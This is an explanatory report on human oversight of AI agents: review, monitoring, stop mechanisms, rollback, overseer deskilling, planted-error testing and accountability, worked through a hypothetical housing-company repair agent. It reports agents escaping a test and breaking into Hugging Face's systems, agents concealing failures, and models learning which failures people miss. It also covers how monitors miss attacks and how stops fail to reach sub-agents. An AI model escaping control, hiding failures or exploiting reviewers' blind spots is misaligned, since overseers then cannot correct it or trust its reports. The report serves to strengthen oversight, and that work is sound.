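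In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent begins. Developers asked for a draft plan, questioned it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes they wrote the most important lines of code themselves. One developer learned to do this after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later in another.

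It is hard to know how much to spell out for an agent. A developer who asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T may get code that does only that, whereas an experienced colleague would also have added a setting for the length of the break. But a developer who gives too much detail might as well do the job alone.

When a burst pipe affects nine flats, the housing company's manager and the agent could plan the response together. They might agree to send someone to turn off the water, phone the tenants with priority marks, and then book plumbers one floor at a time. The manager could check each floor before the agent moved on to the next.

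### While the agent works

The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most did not try to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually just glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they found a problem, correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

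Experienced Claude Code users rely on automatic approval more than less experienced users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The data are consistent with Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users actively monitor the agent, and also with the point stressed by the technology news site The Decoder, that they give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The case for better supervision is that new users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Users who have turned approvals off can only interrupt, and they do so more often. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. A person can therefore stay involved without watching every step.

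But even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those they watched. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approvals. Some users interrupted because Claude was slow or stuck, which they can often notice without reading what it is doing. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

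Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Someone would have to count the harmful actions in uninterrupted turns to tell whether people were supervising better or only supervising less. Software is easier to test than most work, so Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

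### After the agent has finished

The form of oversight that developers discussed most was reviewing an agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes. Developers found reviewing slow because they had not written the code themselves, and they felt they had to check everything again each time the agent fixed something.

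To keep up, they took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, which is fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects gives it the most freedom where the reviewer is least likely to catch a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak reassurance if both agents use similar models.

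### The silent-defect experiment

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how many mistakes these shortcuts let through, which interviews can't show. Its 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short tasks with a programming agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, try it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting each task, they had to get the code through automatic checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

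For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, meaning a fault the checks missed. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

People readily found the faults that the checks exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did, but their confidence hardly changed.

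The table shows how far people got with the silent defects.

| What the person did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so the fact that someone checked is weak evidence that oversight worked. In 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither would necessarily expose the billing fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people had a result that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

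Computer logs and sensors were not much help either. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish people who resolved a defect from people who missed it, so a manager who ranked overseers by this activity could easily reward the wrong people. Those who succeeded took longer (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time without typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, although they probably spent part of the extra time fixing the fault. Neither eye-tracking glasses nor measurements of heart rate and breathing reliably showed who was overseeing well.

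Knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for repairs, the housing company should choose overseers who know about boilers.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades.

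Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the researchers had planted the defects, so the 39% is not a general rate for human review. Still, the same pattern could occur elsewhere. For example, an overseer could open 30 closed heating complaints, see that each log shows a text and no reply, and mark them all as checked, although she would learn more by phoning one of the tenants.

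### Giving reviewers a better record

Perhaps people would catch more mistakes if agents reported their work better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. It leaves users a record, called a trace, that lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

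In the first, people used the ordinary trace while running three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The trace could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in an online food basket and believed it, but the basket held only two.

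The second study compared three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each summary, so the ranking is tentative. Several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process looked reasonable. The developers who judged an agent's work by its plan could have accepted wrong results for the same reason.

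In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

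The results imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. With the new display, people found errors somewhat faster but found no more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The time saved could be due to chance because there were so few participants.

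Green ticks may have added to the false confidence, because the display ticked any requirement that the trace recorded as met, even when it had not been met. The researchers wrote the highlights and checklists by hand, and software that generated them might make further mistakes. The comparison may understate the benefit, though, since participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves.

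Some problems remained with every display. A trace shows only what the agent did, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether it missed a better source. For a repair, the trace might list the three engineers the agent contacted but not a fourth who was free that afternoon. Many small choices, such as whether the family qualified for residents' prices, matter too little to justify interrupting someone but can still change the answer. People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough.

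### What automated monitoring adds

Software can monitor every action an agent takes, faster than any person could. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend software that raises an alert or pauses the agent when its behaviour is unusual or its actions don't match its stated intentions. They also recommend having several independent monitors compare the agent's reports with the system's own logs, and preventing some agents from writing to those logs.

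For plainly dangerous actions, human review may add little to a good automatic checker. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted commands, its checker stopped 937 and human testers refused 143. Only six of the commands the testers refused had got past the checker, so using both would have stopped 943. Inside Anthropic, the same checker stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 software units called pods.

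Results from real use are encouraging but less certain. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so some of the gap may come from who uses which setting. The checker also missed 12% of deliberate test attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and still missed 7% after Apollo helped Anthropic strengthen it.

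Someone still has to judge a monitor's alerts. Suppose the housing company's monitor flags 5% of the 1,080 routine actions, or 54 a day. Only three routine actions are wrong on the winter day described earlier, so at least 51 of the alerts would be false alarms. Each overseer would get about 14 alerts a day, most of them false, and might soon start dismissing them.

Monitoring software compares behaviour with a rule or with what is normal, so it would not have flagged the repair agent for closing heating complaints after an hour's silence. A person had to decide that the target was wrong. People also have to decide how much a missed repair matters and when a problem is serious enough to stop the agent for every tenant.

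### What a usable stop requires

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a system requires a stop button and someone who has the authority to use it and knows what evidence justifies doing so. Perez used two language models to classify incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 cases. Where a stop had been possible, the missing means were mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for economic and societal harms.

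People who are allowed to stop an agent may still not do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The housing company should name the people who may stop the agent without asking, and tell them that nobody will punish them for stopping it by mistake. It could let any overseer or scheduler pause the agent but require a manager to restart it.

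The stop signal also has to reach every sub-agent, an agent that another agent has started. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see sub-agents. If the repair agent has handed bookings to a sub-agent, pausing the main agent may not stop the sub-agent from booking plumbers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* recommends building the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot interfere with it. For instance, the company could cancel the digital keys that the agent and its sub-agents use, which would lock out even forgotten sub-agents.

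Sometimes people outside the organisation running an agent have to act first. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face cut off the intruders before it knew whose they were, and OpenAI took four days to identify them as its own. An organisation under attack can shut an unknown agent out of its own systems, but whoever runs the agent has to halt it everywhere else.

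Stopping an agent should leave things in a safe state. The EU AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an analysis of much larger risks, notes that people who argue for an off switch usually assume that using it won't create a greater hazard. If the company simply turned its agent off on a freezing night, tenants' messages would go unanswered. A safer stop would block new routine bookings, send incoming messages to the person on call, and let emergency visits go ahead. The Singapore document also recommends intermediate steps, such as slowing, pausing or isolating an agent, before shutting it down completely.

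The company also needs to know how long a stop takes. Suppose an update at 8 a.m. makes the agent send plumbers to electrical faults, and an overseer notices at 10 a.m. If the agent spreads its 1,200 daily actions evenly over ten hours, it has taken 240 by then, including, say, 30 wrong bookings. If its sub-agents check for a stop signal only between jobs, and this delays the stop by ten minutes, the agent will take another 20 actions and make two or three more wrong bookings. Noticing the fault an hour sooner would have prevented about 15 wrong bookings, many more than a faster stop would.

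Finally, someone has to decide when the agent may start again. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The housing company could save the logs, fix the update, and let the agent resume lookups first. A person would approve its bookings for the next day.

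### Undoing what the agent did

After the agent is stopped, 30 plumbers are still on their way to electrical faults. Tenants have read the texts and may have taken the morning off work. Under the Singapore document, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. That could be the deployer, the platform provider or both, so their contract should settle who does what.

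There are two ways to repair the damage afterwards, and one way to leave time to prevent it.

| Method | How it works | For the wrong bookings (invented) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores records to an earlier state | Changes the repair records back to "electrician needed" | Cannot change anything outside the company's systems |
| Compensation | Takes new actions to make up for the old ones | Cancels the plumbers, pays their call-out fees, books electricians and apologises to tenants | Costs money and leaves some of the harm |
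| Delayed execution | Holds an action for a set time before it takes effect | Holds each routine booking for 20 minutes so that staff can cancel it | Slows the work and helps only if someone notices in time |

Rollback can undo too much or too little. If the company restored its whole database to eight o'clock, it would also delete every fault report tenants had made since then. It needs to reverse only the agent's changes, which is much easier if the agent has its own identity in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to return a system to behaviour known to be good. For the repair agent, that would mean removing the faulty update, which would prevent more wrong bookings but would not cancel any of the 30 already made.

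Compensating for an agent's mistake depends on other people. A plumber may agree to turn round, and a tenant may accept an apology, but the company can't force either of them. Before letting the agent take an action, the company should work out how it would make up for a mistake and check that this is possible. Andrew's agent, for example, could cancel a stranger's place on a gym waiting list but could not restore it.

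Delaying an action that is hard to reverse makes it easy to cancel until it runs. The security agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A timed delay gives less protection, because the action goes ahead if nobody reviews it in time. In the example, a 20-minute hold would let the company cancel only about five of the 30 bookings, because the overseer took two hours to notice the fault. A longer hold would let the company cancel more bookings but make every tenant wait longer.

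The company should therefore set a separate delay for each type of action. Contractors can usually wait until the next day for payment, which gives staff time to notice a changed bank account. The agent should book an emergency heating engineer at once, because a night without heat is much worse than having to cancel an unnecessary visit.

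## Checking that human oversight still works

Holding a contractor's payment until the next day helps only if someone then notices that the bank account has changed. An overseer who was good at spotting such changes when the hypothetical housing company installed its agent may be worse at it a year later, and the decline may not appear in the log. The company therefore has to check its human oversight as well as its agent.

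### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people might get worse at supervising a machine the longer it runs well. Engineers automate an industrial plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Automation removes the everyday practice that would prepare them to do this. Failures also tend to be unusual, so they demand more skill than the ordinary work did.

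Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build by acting and seeing the results. Watching the plant is a poor substitute for operating it, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

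Bainbridge was also concerned that the first people to supervise an automated plant, who had usually run it by hand, relied on skills that their successors might never acquire. The housing company's four overseers likewise learned about repairs by arranging them, but someone hired next year may know about repairs only from reading the agent's proposals.

### From tired overseers to a worse agent

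In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, people get less practice at both. They lose track of what the agent is doing and rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it reads well. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar cases where a person is most needed.

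Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make the agent worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may quickly approve a plan that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if nobody intends it, and these make the next overseer less careful. A model might also learn which failures people rarely notice.

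Some companies already collect feedback that could start such a loop. According to IMDA, the recruitment company X0PA can use recruiters' overrides and comments to refine its agents. If the housing company's supplier did the same, then whenever a tired overseer approved a wrongly closed heating complaint, the agent could learn that closing it was right.

The loop in which careless approvals make agents harder to oversee is still a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures. But they don't identify a deployed agent that has become harder to oversee in this way.

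### What researchers have measured

The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

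The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain it (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill from using AI.

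A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

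An overseer is more like the Polish doctors, because she works with the agent every day. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For its six experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Beginners may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations.

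Mitchell and colleagues also cite Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), which recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. It reported the weakest connections between brain regions in the chatbot group. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants and note that only 18 completed the final session. They add that a group with fewer "significant connections" did not necessarily have weaker brain activity, because the term only meant that a connection was stronger in one group than in another. The study is weak evidence about essay writing and even weaker evidence about supervising agents.

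The other studies are suggestive at best. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a study of 666 people by Gerlich, in which those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. But the reason may be that people who think less critically use AI more. An experiment on programming is closer to the work of overseeing an agent. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found, with at most 35 participants, that AI tools sped up their work but slowed them down when they later looked for bugs. This suggests they understood that code less well, but it doesn't show that they lost the ability to program.

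None of these studies followed people whose main job was to supervise an agent, so the claim that oversight itself wears people down is plausible but unproven. Deployers should test it on their own overseers.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how much to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The comparison with search engines does seem too optimistic, but their reply also relies on the brain study and on people's reports that their attention fades. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support.

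Mitchell and colleagues propose several tools for explaining and logging what agents do, but they are less hopeful than others that such tools will solve the problem. They point out that a reader needs good judgement to use an explanation, and that a persuasive one can make her trust a wrong answer. A better display also can't prevent the fatigue of a long session or make an unqualified person competent. Their argument is convincing, partly because the record that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned did not help people find more errors.

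The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Training on users' preferences may not help, because users tend to prefer confident, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less careful. Developers should therefore train on approvals only after checking them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. The housing company could make this a condition of its contract with the supplier.

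### Four measures and how they mislead

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to review them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking how often reviewers ask for more evidence. The latter measure is their own proposal and has not been tested.

| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
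|---|---|---|
| Override rate (the share of proposed actions that overseers reject or change) | It falls towards zero | The agent may have improved, or overseers may be rejecting sound actions and keeping the rate up |
| Review time | It drops while approvals stay level, or is no longer for complicated actions | Experienced people work faster, and a long review may include a phone call about something else |
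| Requests for more evidence | Overseers stop opening photographs or phoning tenants when a lot is at stake | A well-designed request may already contain the evidence, and people can open a file without reading it |
| Planted errors | Overseers approve actions that the company knows are wrong | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. Such a reviewer may be careless, but if three reviewers approve everything, a fourth who rejects some cases may be the only one doing the job properly. Managers should read that reviewer's cases before drawing conclusions.

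### What a low override rate could mean

On the housing company's original winter day, the agent gets nine of its 120 consequential actions wrong, an error rate of 7.5%. Suppose the overseers review all 120, catch 80% of the errors and reject nothing else. They then override about seven actions:

override rate = error rate × catch rate = 7.5% × 80% = 6%

Suppose the override rate has dropped to 1%, or about one action a day. If the agent still makes nine errors a day, the overseers are catching only about one of them. But careful overseers would produce the same rate if the agent had improved and made only one or two errors a day.

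To find out which is true, somebody has to recheck actions the overseers approved. If the agent hasn't improved, about eight of the 119 approved actions each day are wrong. A staff member who rechecked 150 approved actions by phoning tenants and contractors would find about ten errors. If the agent has improved and the overseers are still careful, she would probably find one or none.

A rate of 6% isn't necessarily reassuring either. In seven overrides, the overseers could have caught one real error and wrongly refused six sound repairs, so the company should recheck some of the overrides too.

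### Planting errors

A company can measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors, because it already knows the right answer. Anthropic did this by inserting dangerous commands into its testers' permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of forbidden items into X-rays.

Suppose the housing company plants 40 errors over a month, two each working day, and its overseers catch 28. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, roughly two to four of the nine daily errors get through. The company had hoped for a catch rate of 80%, which is still within the interval. If it planted 160 errors and the overseers again caught 70%, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%, and the company would know that the catch rate was below its target.

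Planting many errors quickly can make overseers stop trusting the agent, which is why Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate. Two planted errors a day are a modest addition to nine real ones, but they would at least double the total if the agent made only one or two. As the agent improves, the company should plant fewer errors and wait longer for a clear result. It should also tell overseers that it plants errors, without saying when, and show them afterwards which ones they missed.

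The software must block a planted action even if an overseer approves it, or the test could close a real tenant's complaint. The company can use old cases with the names changed for these tests, but it can plant only the kinds of error its managers have thought of. The managers accepted an hour's silence as a reason to close a heating complaint, so they would not have planted such a closure as an error. Calls to tenants could reveal that error.

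### The risk of workplace surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. If managers demanded a 6% override rate, overseers could reach it by refusing seven actions at random.

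The figures are also too imprecise to rank individuals. If the four overseers share the 40 planted errors equally, each sees ten. If one catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for that person's detection rate is about 40% to 89%, a range that includes both poor and excellent performance. More intrusive monitoring may not help, since sensors did not reliably identify good reviewers in the silent-defect experiment.

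The company should therefore report results for the whole team and show each overseer's individual results only to that overseer. It should agree with the overseers beforehand on what it records and when it deletes the data, and promise not to use the results for pay or discipline.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, reports that no study has traced which practices prevent this loss of understanding outside the classroom. A deployer should therefore test each remedy by comparing catch rates before and after introducing it.

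**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. IMDA wants organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and work to keep those skills. It warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and that nobody may then know how to carry on if an agent breaks down.

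In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half their examinations without the AI after its introduction, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. Practice alone may therefore not be enough, and overseers may also need feedback. For example, each overseer could begin a shift by sorting ten repair requests before seeing the agent's proposals, and later compare those decisions with what the engineers found. New overseers could first spend a few weeks booking repairs with the schedulers.

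Overseers can rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. The half-hour limit on attention suggests that people watching a quiet screen should rotate often. But Bainbridge also observed that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If the housing company swapped overseers every half hour during a burst pipe, nobody would have time to understand the situation. Rotation is better suited to routine approvals, which an overseer can judge one at a time.

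**Limits on workload.** Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so the limit might start at 50 decisions per overseer per day. Each overseer already handles 30 requests and perhaps 14 alerts, so a cold snap could easily push the total over the limit, and the company would then need trained reserve staff. A limit based on programmers' prompts may not suit repairs, so the company should also compare catch rates early and late in the shift.

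**Separating overseers from those who gain by approval.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's actions going ahead should oversee it, and that employers drop targets that discourage careful review. They support this with a strong argument about incentives but no experimental evidence. If the person who gains also knows the most about boilers, the company could change her bonus instead of barring her from oversight.

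Rotation, breaks and role separation have the advantage that they don't depend on an overseer noticing that her own judgement is slipping.

### When to reduce the agent's autonomy

The company should decide in advance how many missed errors would make it change the agent, or managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Suppose it allows at most two consequential errors a day to get past the overseers. If the agent makes nine a day, the overseers must catch at least 78% of them. At the measured rate of 70%, an average of 2.7 a day get through. If a larger test confirms this, and training and a lighter workload don't help, the company should reduce the agent's autonomy.

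Asking the same overseers to approve more actions would probably make things worse. Replacing some of the agent's decisions with a fixed rule would be better. Seven of the nine errors on the original winter day are wrongly closed heating complaints, so the company could make the agent book an engineer for every heating complaint unless the tenant confirms that the heating works. This would prevent all seven errors and reduce the number of approval requests. If the overseers still caught 70% of errors, they would miss an average of 0.6 of the remaining two a day. Without the rule, they would have to catch 93% of all nine to do as well.

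The rule would send engineers to some homes where the heating already works. If those visits became too expensive, the company could again let the agent propose closing complaints in a few hundred homes, and phone every tenant there to check.

The housing company should withdraw some actions from the agent without waiting for a month of test results. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build a plant that can fail too fast for people to respond if there is no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The company can apply the same standard to any action that could seriously hurt a tenant before an overseer or a software check could stop it.

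## Establishing who answers for an agent's actions

Some errors will reach tenants however carefully the invented housing company limits and checks its agent. Suppose the agent proposes closing a heating complaint from an 84-year-old tenant who has not answered a text. An overseer approves the closure, and the tenant goes to hospital after a night without heating. Her family asks who is responsible.

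That is really four questions, and the answers can differ:

- What caused the complaint to close? The agent proposed it because the managers had set a four-hour target and the supplier's software treated silence as an answer. The overseer then approved it.
- Who could have prevented it? The managers and the supplier could have, and so could the overseer if the request told her enough.
- Who must explain what happened and put it right? The company must, because the tenant is its tenant.
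- Who pays? The company probably pays first, and may then try to recover some of the money from the supplier.

People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered the rest. The overseer's click helped cause the cold night, but she may have had no way of knowing it would. The company may owe the tenant money even if no employee did anything blameworthy.

### What logs and identities settle

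Security teams usually approach accountability by giving each agent its own identity and logging everything it does. To investigate the closed complaint properly, someone would need this log, which would show which agent proposed the closure, who approved it and when.

But the log only partly establishes the cause. It doesn't show whether the agent would have kept the complaint open under a different target, so someone has to rerun the case to find out. It also can't show whether the managers should have seen the problem coming, or what the company owes the tenant.

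*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came from a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, points out that one agent may combine a model, tools and services from several firms, each holding some of the records. Laws assign duties to roles such as "provider" and "deployer", which don't always match who controlled a particular step.

Fuller logs also increase surveillance. A record detailed enough to explain the heating complaint would include details of the tenant's health and when she was at home. The experts suggest basing people's access on their role and keeping evidence of incidents longer than routine data. The housing company could let overseers see a flat's repair history but show messages about illness only to whoever investigates a complaint.

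### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't fully predict what the machines will do and their operators can't fully control it, so blaming either seems unfair. Agents appear to widen the gap, because the supplier, the model's developer and the deployer can each say that any harm came from a combination none of them designed.

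Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to shut it. An overseer who approves "reset instructions sent, no further contact" is in much the same position, because those words show that the instructions were sent but not whether they worked.

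Logs can make this worse. A search for who approved the closure returns the overseer's name but not the name of the manager who gave her 300 requests that day, because the agent's log didn't record the manager's decision. Elish's historical cases show that people can misplace blame in this way, but not how often they do.

The responsibility gap is less of a practical problem than it first seems. Perhaps nobody deserves moral blame for some harms an agent causes, but someone can still have a duty to explain and pay for them. An organisation can accept those duties before it switches the agent on.

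### Assigning duties in advance

IMDA divides the work of running an agent among four groups inside an organisation. Senior decision-makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and try to break them. Users complete their training, follow the rules and report faults.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, for example, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal research reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the job is suitable for AI and remains accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls and access. The AI Factory, PwC's in-house developer, builds the system and watches for changes in the underlying models, so that users don't have to. Users check each draft for accuracy and completeness before using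 it.

The best feature of this arrangement is that it gives duties to people other than the final reviewers. If a new version of the model starts inventing figures, the AI Factory should notice, and the owner has to answer for whether reviewers had a fair chance of catching them. But the case only describes who should do what, and gives no example of the arrangement still working after a serious mistake. Even with formally assigned duties, a reviewer with ten minutes to check a 90-page draft would still be a moral crumple zone.

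Deployers can extend the same approach to outside firms through contracts. IMDA advises them to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. It also advises them to ask suppliers for narrowly limited access keys and logs of every tool call. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer can look elsewhere or give the agent less sensitive work.

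The housing company's contract could require its supplier to report faults within 24 hours, preserve the logs and pay for certain losses, which would divide the cost between the two companies. The tenant signed neither the contract nor the permission table, so she should be able to claim from her landlord and leave the companies to settle their shares afterwards.

### Can software work out who is responsible?

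Some computer scientists want to go further and calculate each party's share of responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents continuously record which component did what, which party is responsible for each component, and what that party could have foreseen. The paper calls this explicit provenance.

They define a party's causal contribution as the difference that its decisions made to the chance of harm:

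contribution = chance of harm as things happened − chance of harm without that party's decisions

Suppose the tenant's chance of a cold night was 90%. Without the managers' target it would have been 10%, and without the supplier's rule about silence it would have been 20%. The managers' contribution is then 0.8 and the supplier's is 0.7. These add up to more than 1 because changing either decision would have prevented most of the harm.

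Each party is responsible in proportion to its contribution to the harm, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The standard is what a well-informed party in that role should have expected, so a supplier can't avoid responsibility by neglecting to test its product. Any responsibility left unassigned goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed that gap but didn't.

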